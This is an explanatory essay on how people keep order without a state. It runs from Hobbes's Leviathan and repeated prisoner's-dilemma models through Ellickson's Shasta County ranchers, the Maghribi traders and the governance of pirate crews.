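# Order without a sovereign: private protection and self-enforcing arrangements

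## What is order without a sovereign, and why should it be hard to keep?

Order without a sovereign means that people keep violence and theft rare enough to plan, work and trade, without an enforcer strong enough to overpower any other party in their territory. Such an enforcer, or sovereign, is usually a state today and was often a king or a conqueror in the past. Order in this sense does not require harmony or justice. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people can have order without a sovereign, and economists, anthropologists, historians and legal scholars have since brought models and evidence to the question.

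In 1651, at the end of the English civil wars, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published the classic argument that people cannot keep order without a sovereign.

### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people differ in body and mind, but never by enough to make anyone safe, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. This rough equality makes order hard to keep, because everyone can hope to get what he wants by force and nobody is strong enough to stop worrying about the rest.

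Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people fight over things they cannot both have, diffidence (his word for distrust) makes them fight for safety, and glory makes them fight for reputation, over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion. Diffidence matters most to the argument, because it can lead people to fight even when none of them has bad motives. A farmer who wants nothing beyond his own field knows that his neighbours may combine to seize it, and that they may suspect him of similar plans. Waiting is dangerous, so it is reasonable for him to master as many others as he can before they grow dangerous, which Hobbes calls anticipation. A few people who enjoy conquest make matters worse, since those who would happily live "within modest bounds" cannot hold out for long by defence alone. Everyone who strikes first out of fear also gives his neighbours more reason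 to be afraid.

War in this sense need not involve much fighting. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not a shower or two. When people expect violence, nobody plants, builds or ships goods, because someone else may take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

Hobbes argues that people can't simply agree to stop fighting, because whoever performs his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow; "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. He considers two things that might strengthen a promise, pride in keeping one's word and fear of the consequences of breaking it, but finds pride too rare to rely on. People keep promises out of fear only if there is someone to be afraid of, and among rough equals nobody knows who would win until they have fought. Chapter 15,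 *Of Other Laws of Nature*, concludes that people can rely on agreements only under a coercive power that threatens a punishment greater than the gain from breaking them.

In chapter 17 Hobbes argues that people can't get security just by banding together. A small band is unsafe because a few extra men on the other side are enough to decide a fight, which invites an attack. In a large crowd where each follows his own judgement, people get in one another's way, and they turn on each other once they have no common enemy. An alliance for a single war dissolves when the war ends. This is why he says that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy is for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. But this agreement is itself a promise that nobody yet has the power to enforce. Hobbes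 also allows for sovereignty by conquest, which avoids this difficulty.

Hobbes's evidence is thin. He points to people who lock their doors and travel armed even under the law, to American peoples who he says have no government beyond small families, and to the slide from peaceful government into civil war. Locked doors are evidence of distrust, which falls well short of war. Civil war shows what happens just after an enforcer collapses, before people have had time to build anything in its place. Hobbes also concedes that kings, who have no power above them, face each other in the "posture of gladiators" without causing the misery he predicts for individuals, because they protect their subjects' industry. So even by his own account, life without a common power is not always miserable.

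A passage in chapter 15 weakens Hobbes's case for a sovereign more. Hobbes imagines a Fool who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a state of war without confederates, and that a man who cheats his confederates cannot expect any group to admit or keep him except by mistake, which he cannot sensibly count on. Hobbes restricts this reply to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance. But the first of these is the very case that worried him in chapter 14. If fear of exclusion gives the second party good reason to keep his word, the first party has some reason to trust him, even without a sovereign. Hobbes can still answer that passion often defeats such reasons. The dispute then depends on how often it does and how reliably people detect cheats, and settling either question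 requires evidence.

### The reply from repeated games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives Hobbes's answer to the Fool an exact form. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
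| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet once, A does better by cheating whatever B does: A gets 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In *Contractual nullification of economically-detrimental state-made laws* (2006), the economist Bruce Benson observes that most arguments for the necessity of coercive backing are versions of this one-shot game. He argues that many real dealings are nothing like it because the parties expect to deal again.

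Now suppose the parties meet repeatedly. The weight on the future, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Someone who does not mind waiting, but sees a one-in-ten chance after each round that the dealings will end, has a δ of 0.9. Suppose also that each party follows a rule game theorists call grim trigger, under which it cooperates until somebody cheats and then cheats for ever.

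If A keeps cooperating, A's payoffs add up to

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A cheats now, A gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3δ + δ, which simplifies to 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so **δ ≥ 1/2**.

Cheating wins one extra point today and loses one point in every round after that. Those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) points today, which is at least one point when δ is a half or more. The comparison is the same in every later round, so long as nobody has yet cheated. The threat to cheat for ever in response is also believable, because once both parties expect cheating, one who cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1. Neither therefore has to be forced to carry out the punishment. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party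 keeps the rule because, given what the other will do, breaking it would gain them nothing.

The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016) gives the general formula as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator divided by how much more mutual cooperation yields than mutual cheating. In the table, g is 1. If a lone cheat got 3.5 instead of 3, g would be 1.5 and the threshold would be 0.6.

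For this to work, the partners must meet again and must not know which meeting will be the last. In a known last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Expecting that, they also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yet people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss one explanation. If each party suspects a small chance that the other does not reason this way, both may benefit from protecting a reputation.

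Cheating must also be visible, because if no one knows who committed a theft, retaliation either doesn't happen or falls on the wrong person. And the victim must survive and be able to retaliate, which excludes any game in which a first attack can eliminate the other side. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore a much better answer to Hobbes's point about broken promises than to his argument about anticipation, or striking first, which it leaves largely intact.

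Finally, the punisher must be better off punishing than not. With two parties and grim trigger he is, as the 0 against 1 comparison shows. But when refusing to cooperate is too mild a penalty, someone has to make himself worse off to harm the cheat. Since the original damage is already done, he would rather let the matter drop, and will punish only if he expects to suffer for failing to. Somebody must then be willing to punish him, somebody else must be willing to punish that person, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the penalties may have to grow harsher at each step, and that when people discount the future there is a limit to how harsh a penalty can be.

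Their solution is to punish for a fixed number of rounds and then, if there are more than two parties, to move to an outcome that rewards those who did their share. With two parties who care enough about the future, a fixed spell of mutual punishment always suffices. With more, their proof needs a further condition, roughly that the parties' payoffs can vary separately, so that the punisher can be rewarded without also rewarding the cheat. Enforcement therefore does not need a sovereign at the end of the chain, but it does require people to know a lot about who cheated, who punished and who shirked.

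### Why possible does not mean likely

An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing his own conduct alone. The general result behind all this, the folk theorem, is that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if everyone puts enough weight on the future and each party gets more than the worst payoff the others can force on him. That worst payoff is 1 in the table.

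Steady cooperation is an equilibrium, and so is cheating in every round, which remains one however much or little the players value the future. Some unattractive arrangements lie in between. Suppose that in every five rounds A cheats twice while B always cooperates, so that A averages 2.4 per round and B averages 1.2. If any departure from this pattern leads to mutual cheating for ever, B does better to accept it than to protest and get only 1. The arrangement looks much like paying tribute, yet it is as self-enforcing as fair trade. Showing that order can hold without a sovereign therefore does not show that it will, or that the people living under it would call it fair.

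Laboratory experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Most treatments were repeated games in which the experimenters set δ directly as the probability of another round. By their seventh game, about 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14 per cent when it could not. The threshold clearly matters, but about half of subjects still cheated in the opening round when it was met.

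Much of the reason is the loss a cooperator suffers when the other side cheats, which the threshold formula leaves out. This is Hobbes's worry about performing first. The algebra for grim trigger assumes that the other party follows the same rule, but a real person cannot be sure of that. Suppose A thinks that B follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always cheats. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is worthwhile for A only if p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. A must therefore be certain of B when δ is 1/2, but p need only be 1/2 when δ is 2/3, and 1/9 when δ is 0.9.

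Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate more when they need less confidence that the other player will cooperate, especially once a 50% chance is enough. In one treatment they cite, δ was 0.75 and the temptation was the same as in the table, so cooperation was an equilibrium by a wide margin. But the loss from being cheated was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation, and very few subjects cooperated. People would probably demand even more assurance if being cheated could get them killed.

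People can reduce that loss by starting with small trades. Benson describes entrepreneurs in Vietnam who inspected a prospective partner's plant, asked around and arranged a small trade. If it went well, the next was larger, but they committed substantial sums only after several deals. This method is slow, so it offers little to someone who soon needs a large commitment from a stranger.

Order is also harder to keep in large groups. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) lists assumptions that seem natural for a few players but become unrealistic for many. One is that people are patient enough for the size of their group. The weight they put on the future may be ample for two partners but far too low for ten thousand. Another is that they share information, whereas a person in a large society may know exactly how his current partner behaved and almost nothing about anyone else.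 A third is that everyone is rational. In a large enough population someone will not be, so a scheme that collapses at the first unexplained offence will not last.

### Who does the enforcing

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the injured party punishes. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson classified the alternatives in his book *Order Without Law* (1991). His later article *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist* restates the scheme with five controllers, meaning sources of restraint on what a person does.

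| Controller | Rules | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | personal ethics | guilt |
| The other party | norms and contracts | retaliation or other self-help |
| The community | norms | gossip, ostracism or worse |
| Organisations | the organisation's rules | fines, bans, expulsion |
| Government | law | enforcement by the state |

The last three are third-party enforcement, since someone other than the victim does the punishing. Ellickson's example comes from the 2014 football World Cup, where the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini, on the shoulder. Suárez's conscience evidently did not stop him. Brazilian prosecutors brought no case, Chiellini did not sue, and no opponent seems to have taken revenge on the field in the next two years. FIFA, football's world governing body, banned Suárez from the game for four months and from nine Uruguay matches, and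 fined him 100,000 Swiss francs.

Ellickson uses the scheme to argue against legal centralism, a term he borrows from the economist Oliver Williamson for the belief that law is the main thing holding behaviour in check. He counts Hobbes as a distinguished early legal centralist, which is mostly fair, although Hobbes's answer to the Fool relies on the third row of the table. Ellickson thinks that in a close-knit group, whose members have good information about each other and expect to keep dealing with each other, informal penalties often deter a would-be offender more than legal ones do. His reasons match the conditions for the repeated game, because members see the cheating and will meet the cheat again.

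Private organisations can resemble governments, since they too can have written rules, tribunals and officers. Ellickson distinguishes the two on the grounds that a government has a particular territory and seeks ultimate control over private violence within it, while an organisation usually has no territory and does not seek that control. An organisation that acquired both the territory and the control would be hard to tell from a state.

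### No sovereign, or a sovereign out of reach

FIFA's ban on Suárez is private enforcement, but it is not order without a sovereign. FIFA is a charity under Swiss law, and Swiss courts can review the rulings of the arbitral body that heard his final appeal. The Brazilian police would also have come if someone had pulled a knife on the pitch.

Richman, in *Norms and Law*, criticizes scholars for conflating two mechanisms. In the "shadow of the law", custom and social pressure have force because credible legal rights back them, while in "order without law" they have to work without that support. The second mechanism needs dividing again, because people can lack a sovereign's help in different ways. Some places and periods have had no sovereign because no party could overpower the rest. In others, a sovereign exists but is too far away, too expensive to call on, or unwilling to enforce a particular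 bargain because it is illegal.

The difference affects how much a case can prove. A distant sovereign may never hear of a broken promise but still send soldiers after a massacre, and that prospect limits how far any quarrel is likely to go. It may also keep a strong local party from conquering its neighbours, which is the danger Hobbes thought no private arrangement could prevent. A sovereign that hunts the people concerned, however, makes cooperation harder, because it shortens their expected future together and so lowers δ. When a community seems to have managed without a ruler, it therefore helps to ask whether anyone with overwhelming force would have intervened if one member had killed another and taken his property.

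## How do neighbours and traders punish cheating without a court?

Rural residents of Shasta County, in northern California, deal with straying cattle almost entirely among themselves, even though the county has courts and a detailed law of trespass. The neighbour whose grass a stray cow is eating usually phones its owner. This makes the county a good place to study informal punishment. But the sheriff would still respond to a killing, so the county is not evidence of what would happen if there were no sheriff.

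### Straying cattle in Shasta County

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase used the example of a rancher and a farmer to argue that, if bargaining cost nothing, the two would settle on the same herds and fences whichever of them the law held liable for straying cattle. Shasta County offered a test because liability there depended on the area. In "closed range" an owner must pay for any property damage his trespassing cattle do, even if he was not careless. In "open range", which is most of the county, he generally owes nothing when cattle wander on to unfenced land. Since 1945 the county board had closed the range in one area after another, and Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, set out to learn whether the closures changed anything.

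Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small holdings that often belong to newcomers from the cities. The others were with people such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over the range laws, so the sample was not random, and he thought they were probably older, wealthier and longer settled than their neighbours. He also suspected a few of making their own conduct sound better than it was, so he checked their accounts against court files, aerial photographs and other people's versions.

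Most landowners (21 of the 25 he asked) knew which kind of range they lived in, but they had the law itself partly wrong. A cattle owner in open range is liable if he deliberately drives his animals on to a neighbour's land, or if they break through a fence that meets the legal standard. The landowners believed he was never liable. Neither of the two most sophisticated open-range ranchers knew the rule about fences. Lawyers and adjusters did worse in some respects. They tended to think that an owner in closed range was liable only if negligent, and one adjuster thought the whole county was closed.

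These mistakes hardly mattered, because nearly everyone followed a different rule, that an owner is responsible for his animals wherever they stray. One rancher compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner cooked by someone else's wife. A second norm softens this rule by expecting neighbours to put up with minor damage. The neighbour telephones the owner, who is expected to apologise and fetch the animal quickly. If that is difficult, the animal may stay for months and eat perhaps $10 to $100 worth of feed, but ranchers almost never send a bill. Coase was therefore right that the liability rule would not affect fences and herds, but he expected neighbours to bargain around the law, and they instead ignored it because learning and using it took time and money.

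Neighbours keep a rough mental account of who owes whom, which stops careless owners from exploiting their patience. They share water supplies, fence repairs and a volunteer fire brigade, so a debt over cattle can cancel a debt over something else, and they expect to deal with each other for years. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a large rancher, Frank Ellis. Ellis offered to replace it, but Brennan declined, partly because he had stacked the hay in the open and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. Money is a poor way to settle such debts because it suggests that the parties are strangers, so someone whose goat eats a neighbour's tomatoes should help replant them.

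When a neighbour does not make up for what he owes, the victim is entitled to get even. The mildest measure is gossip, which works on families who plan to stay for generations. After that, the victim may drive trespassing animals somewhere very inconvenient for their owner, or threaten to kill them if they return. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. Another rancher told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a neighbour's bull. The official replied that he would have "deaf ears", and the rancher says he went ahead. Killing a trespassing animal is a crime in California, so this order depends partly on illegal acts.

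A further step is to complain to officials, which ranchette owners do more readily than ranchers. The next is an informal claim for money, and the last is to turn to a lawyer. In most years nobody in the county files a suit over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

Ellis was hard to punish informally. He ran large herds loose and did not care what the ranchette owners thought of him. They complained to the cattlemen's association, expecting him to care at least about his reputation among other ranchers, but he didn't. Some residents reportedly began stealing his cattle, and one suggested a T-shirt reading "Eat Ellis Beef. Everyone in Oak Run Does!" A neighbour, Doug Heinz, seized three of his animals and sued him for $750. Ellis countersued for much more, and they settled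 for $300 and some lawyer's fees. Under pressure from a county supervisor, Ellis built three miles of fence, but he had his men tear it down when he left in 1982. Gossip and rustling had failed to drive him out; he left because beef prices had fallen and his banks, backed by the law, had taken his cattle.

### Do close-knit groups find good rules?

In 1986 Ellickson used this material to propose a general hypothesis that the norms governing relations among members of a group tend to maximise the members' total wealth, unless certain "social imperfections" interfere. In his later book, he replaced wealth with welfare and limited the claim to close-knit groups, in which "informal power is broadly distributed among group members" (quoted in Yngvesson's *Beastly Neighbors*).

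The cattle norms fit the hypothesis reasonably well. An owner can usually control his own animals more easily than his neighbours can fence them out, and if everyone suffers about as many trespasses as he causes, ignoring the small ones saves them all the trouble of settling. But the hypothesis concerns only the members' total welfare. A norm could raise that total while making some members worse off, and could also harm outsiders, whose losses aren't counted.

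Yngvesson, an anthropologist, doubts that the county was as close-knit as Ellickson's theory requires. Established ranchers had land, long friendships with officials and a lobby that kept most of the range open. Ranchette owners had few allies and little money for lawsuits over small sums. She suggests that what Ellickson calls neighbourly restraint may have been a lack of alternatives. She also objects to his treating Ellis and Heinz as deviants, since the feud was part of a wider struggle over whether ranchers or newcomers would set the rules.

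Lack of legal rights can't be the whole reason people didn't claim money. Half of those Ellickson quotes on their reasons owned land in closed range, where the law favoured the victim, and ranchers did not sue each other either. But his sample leaned towards established and cooperative people, who had the most reason to describe the local order as fair. A newcomer who said nothing about his trampled garden might have been keeping a mental account, or he might have given up.

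Another criticism is that the state helped keep order in the background. County officials warned ranchers that the board might close the range if they did not restrain an offender. Cattlemen took the threat seriously because closure would weaken their position when a car hit a cow. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, argues that ownership, boundaries, grazing leases and the county itself are all legal creations, so Ellickson has found order without lawyers rather than order without law. Ellickson partly concedes this. Yngvesson quotes his statement that a close-knit group always has foundational rules, "legal or otherwise", that secure basic rights. In Shasta County those rules were legal, and they let neighbours quarrel over hay without fearing that one would seize another's ranch.

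The hypothesis also doesn't explain why groups would settle on good arrangements, since the folk theorem allows lopsided ones as well as fair ones. Caplan (1992), otherwise an admirer of the book, calls this its only weakness. The economist David Friedman raises the same problem in Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*. He conjectures that a small group can adopt a useful norm among its own members, prosper, and attract recruits and imitators. He thinks competition between whole societies would be too slow, because nineteenth-century whalers, whom Ellickson also studied, changed their rules quickly when they began hunting a different species.

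If Friedman's conjecture is right, groups without a ruler will be better at settling disputes between members than at protecting something they all use. Whalers illustrate this. Two captains can gain by agreeing how to divide a whale that one ship harpoons and the other brings in, whatever the rest of the fleet does. A limit on the total catch helps only if everybody observes it, so no two captains have a reason to start one. Whalers developed rules for dividing whales but never a rule limiting the total catch, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

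### The Maghribi traders

Unlike Shasta's neighbours, who could see the cow, merchants who trade across a sea have to trust people they cannot watch. In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Most of what historians know about these traders comes from letters and other papers that survived in a synagogue storeroom in Fustat.

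Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated a fellow member. If a known cheat later sent out goods of his own, agents could cheat him without harming their own reputations. This third-party enforcement by ostracism makes cheating much riskier, because an agent who robs one employer may lose all his future employers.

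But each merchant needs a reason to turn away a capable agent who robbed somebody else. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, restates the explanation from his model, which does not assume that cheats have worse characters than other people. Any job may end for innocent reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a change in trade routes. An agent with a clean record expects other merchants to hire him when that happens, and he would lose that prospect by cheating. A known cheat has no such prospect to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore avoids the cheat to save money, and nobody needs to punish merchants who hire him. Avoiding him saves money only because merchants expect each other to do the same. If they believed that only the victim would react, a cheat would have as much to lose as anyone else, and other merchants would have no reason to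 avoid him.

In the best-known case, people accused Abūn ben Ṣadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained in one letter that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and in another that nobody would go into business with him. In a second case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat said that Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, in Tunisia, had failed to send him money. The merchant appealed to a court several times without result. Yaḥyā wrote that people then turned hostile and his debtors withheld payment.

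Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject the coalition explanation altogether. They point out that business partnerships usually rested on a deed drawn up in court. Traders took debt cases to Jewish judges and sometimes to Muslim ones, and Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Traders also formed partnerships with Muslims, whom the Maghribis could not have controlled by threatening to exclude them. News travelled too slowly, and was too often disputed, for traders to punish cheats collectively. Two brothers in Algeria, for example, wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Edwards and Ogilvie add that if cheats could be readmitted by paying compensation, a merchant might even gain by making a false accusation.

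Greif replies that he never denied that the traders used courts. He argues that the question is whether courts could make a distant agent behave, and he finds little evidence that they could. He counts at most four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and agents in all the references that Edwards and Ogilvie supply. At most six of the 745 documents in one main collection are court papers that could concern trade disputes. The Jewish courts had difficulty finding people who moved away, and they awarded neither damages nor interest. In a case of 1085, a merchant had waited about ten years for an account from his former partner before going to court. Greif also finds between six and ten Muslim agents and partners in a sample with at least 550 Maghribi ones. His theory allows for a few such outsiders, since under it they merely cost more to keep honest.

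The small number of lawsuits is evidence against the claim that traders relied heavily on courts, but it doesn't prove that the courts were weak, because, as Greif himself warns, a court that everyone fears would also hear few cases. The letters are stronger evidence, because they show people who had lost nothing themselves withdrawing from dealings with a man others had accused. Edwards and Ogilvie's *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, the journal version of the critique, accepts that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped with enforcement, so the remaining dispute is over how far that network reached and how much it mattered.

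Greif's own best case also partly supports the critics' worry about accuracy. He quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. A system that punishes on rumour will sometimes ruin honest people, and it may not be able to undo the harm. The traders may have managed their agents without much help from the state, but they lived under one that could overpower any of them. When an alchemist fled Fustat leaving a large debt, the authorities suspected a Maghribi trader's brother of helping him, seized the goods the brother was carrying, and arrested two of the family, who died after torture.

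### When partners keep changing

How widely must news travel for a reputation to keep people honest? The prisoner's dilemma of the previous section gives a rough answer. Suppose that each party meets a new partner every round, and that each later partner of a cheat has a chance q of having heard about him. Partners who have heard cheat him in return, and the others cooperate. An honest person gets 2 a round. A habitual cheat gets 3 in the first round and then, on average, q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3, which is 3 − 2q. Honesty pays at least as well when

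2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ(3 − 2q)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to **qδ ≥ 1/2**.

If everyone hears of the cheating, the weight on the future, δ, must be at least a half, as it was between two fixed partners. If 60 per cent hear, it must be at least 0.83. If fewer than half hear, even the most patient trader will not be deterred, because a cheat can always find enough uninformed victims. The formula is slightly too strict, since it assumes that repeated cheating does not spread the news further. Still, it shows why the speed and reach of merchants' letters matter so much to the argument about the Maghribis.

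The classic treatment of this problem is *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), by the economist Michihiro Kandori. He studied a community in which people change partners every round, as AI agents do in some recent tests, and reached two results under different assumptions about how much people know.

Suppose people know only what has happened to them personally, so they cannot recognise a cheat or warn anybody. Cooperation can still survive if everyone applies grim trigger to the whole community, which means that anyone who has been cheated cheats every later partner. In a community of 1,000 people paired at random each round, a single cheat turns roughly two people in three into cheats within ten rounds, and nearly everyone within thirteen. Someone patient enough will not cheat first, because others will eventually cheat him too.

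The first victim of a cheat is supposed to cheat his next partner, who is almost certainly innocent, and doing so speeds up a collapse that will hurt him as well. He may prefer to absorb the loss and go on cooperating, but if victims do that, the original cheat has nothing to fear. Kandori's proof therefore requires the loss from being cheated to be so large that cooperating becomes too risky once a cheat is at large. It also requires people to be more patient in a larger community, where cheating takes longer to spread back to the person who started it. Glenn Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), showed that cooperation can survive without this large loss if everyone shares a public signal for when to stop punishing. Without some way of stopping, one mistake is enough to end cooperation permanently.

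A community can punish cheating by giving each person a label that his partners can see, such as a reputation, a licence or a membership. Anyone who breaks the rules carries a bad label for a fixed number of rounds. During that time, partners in good standing treat him harshly, and he must accept this to regain his own good standing. Anyone who fails to punish him also gets a bad label. If people are patient, these labels can sustain almost any outcome that benefits everyone, however large the community and however rarely any two members meet. Nobody needs to know a stranger's history as long as the label sums it up correctly.

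Kandori's model assumes that the labels are correct, without specifying who keeps them correct. Among the Maghribis, the labels were what people wrote about each other in letters, and Abūn's troubles show how such a label could outlast the accusation behind it.

### Why the middle of growth can be the worst stage

In *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004), the economist Avinash Dixit models what happens to honesty as a trading world grows. Traders live around a circle, where distance can represent miles or differences of language and custom. They meet nearby traders more often, but gain more from trading with distant ones, who have more unusual things to sell. The farther traders are from a victim of cheating, the less likely they are to hear about it.

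A trader who cheats a neighbour will probably meet someone who has heard about it, but most news of cheating a distant partner never reaches the people he usually deals with. Traders therefore stay honest only with partners within a certain distance. In a small enough circle, that distance covers everyone and all trade is honest. In a larger one, trade with the most distant partners breaks down. Honesty closer to home may also decline, because more of a trader's future partners are strangers who will not have heard how he treated his neighbours, so his good name locally is worth less to him.

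A court can substitute for reputation when traders don't know each other's, but it costs money and is worth the expense only if it makes enough distant trade possible. Members of a group too large for gossip to work and too small to justify a court can be worse off than people in either a smaller or a larger group.

A calculation much cruder than Dixit's model shows the same pattern. Take the rule that qδ must be at least a half, and let δ be 0.9. Suppose that news of cheating always reaches 100 people and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. People then stay honest in groups of up to 180, and each member gets 2 points a round. In a group of 181 they do better by cheating, and each gets 1. Now suppose a court could make everyone honest at a cost of 500 points a round, shared equally. The court would cost a group of 300 more than the group gained from it. A group of 500 would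 break even, and in a group of 1,000 each person would get 1.5 points. Groups of 181 to 500 therefore could not stay honest on their own, and a court would not make them better off.

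## How did pirate crews keep order and restrain their captains?

Pirates could not take their disputes to court, because a judge would have tried them for a capital crime. Yet from 1716 to 1726, English-speaking pirates lived for months at a time in crews of about eighty armed thieves and, according to the economist Peter Leeson, kept fairly good order. Leeson argued in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007) that pirates made rules and kept them because orderly crews made more money, and he extended this explanation in a book, *The Invisible Hook* (2009). Unlike the ranchers of Shasta County, pirates had no sheriff who could stop a quarrel from going too far, because governments were hunting them.

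### A captain nobody could sue

In a chase or a fight, a ship needs one person whose orders are obeyed without debate, so pirates gave their captain complete command in battle. But a captain whom eighty men were used to obeying could also take their loot, cut their rations or beat anyone who complained. A pirate whose captain robbed him could not sue and had only his shipmates to turn to. Hanna (2015), in *Well-Behaved Pirates Seldom Make History*, quotes an account of the pirate Walter Kennedy in which most of the crew had suffered under their officers and so avoided putting "too much Power into the hands of one man".

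Crews elected their captains and could vote them out. Outside battle a captain had no more authority than anyone else, and Leeson and Rogers's *Organizing Crime* mentions only one crew in which he had even a second vote. *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), a collection of pirate lives by an unidentified author who used the name Captain Charles Johnson, describes one captain's removal. In 1718 Charles Vane ordered his crew to run from a French warship that most of them wanted to board. They obeyed because the decision was his during a chase. The next day they voted him a coward and replaced him with the quartermaster, John Rackam. They sent Vane and his supporters away in a small sloop with food and ammunition.

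Pirate crews elected a quartermaster as well as a captain, and the quartermaster held the powers a captain could most easily abuse. He gave out the food, divided the loot, settled quarrels and punished minor offences. Because he did not owe his job to the captain, he could refuse a captain who wanted more than his share. The crew could also remove the quartermaster, or overrule him by a vote.

### The articles of Roberts's crew

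Before a voyage, or when a new company formed, pirates drew up written articles that every member had to accept. Bartholomew Roberts, the most successful captain of the period, had particular reason to want such articles. According to the *General History*, Kennedy had just sailed away with Roberts's ship and a captured Portuguese one while Roberts was chasing another vessel. The remaining men then agreed to the following terms.

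| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Every man has a vote on important matters. |
| Food and drink | All have an equal claim to fresh food and strong drink, unless the crew votes to ration them. |
| Loot | The captain and quartermaster get two shares each; the master, boatswain and gunner one and a half; other officers one and a quarter; everyone else one. |
| Injuries | A man crippled in service gets 800 silver dollars from the common stock, and proportionately less for lesser wounds. |
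| Theft | Anyone who cheats the company of even a dollar's worth is marooned. Anyone who robs a shipmate has his ears and nose slit and is put ashore. |
| Quarrels | No one may strike another on board. Disputes end on shore, with sword and pistol. |
| Battle | Everyone keeps his weapons ready for use. Desertion in battle means death or marooning. |
| Life on board | No gambling for money. Lights go out at eight, and later drinking is on the open deck. |
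| Women and boys | None allowed. A man who brings a woman to sea in disguise dies. |
| Breaking up | Nobody may talk of it until each man has shared £1,000. |

Several of these rules deal with harm one man could do to the whole ship. A brawl below deck might draw in both men's friends or start a fire near the gunpowder, whereas a duel on a beach endangered only the two men quarrelling. The quartermaster went ashore with them, placed them back to back and had them turn and fire. If both missed, they fought with cutlasses, and whoever drew blood first won.

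Everyone gained from capturing a ship, but each man would have preferred somebody else to board it first. The promise of 800 dollars for an injury made going first less ruinous. Near-equal shares gave the men less reason to resent their officers or fight over the captaincy.

### Why the rules held

The 37 pirate ships in Leeson's data had an average crew of about 80. Crews of 150 to 200 were not unusual, and Roberts at his peak led more than 500 men. Any captain was therefore far outnumbered by men whose own rules required them to keep their weapons in working order.

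The numbers mattered more than they might seem to, because the prospect of future earnings was probably too weak to keep a captain honest. Take a crew of 80 on Roberts's scale, with a captain, a quartermaster, three officers on one and a half shares and 75 ordinary men. That makes 83.5 shares, so a prize worth £8,350 pays an ordinary man £100 and the captain £200. Suppose the captain can instead pocket £2,000, after which the crew expels him and he loses £200 on every later prize of the same size. He gains £1,800 at once. If δ is the weight he puts on the next prize relative to this one, honesty pays only when

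200δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,800,

which gives **δ ≥ 0.9**. A captain who saw more than a one-in-ten chance that each prize would be his last would do better to steal, and pirate careers were short. The crew therefore had to be able to take the money back on the spot.

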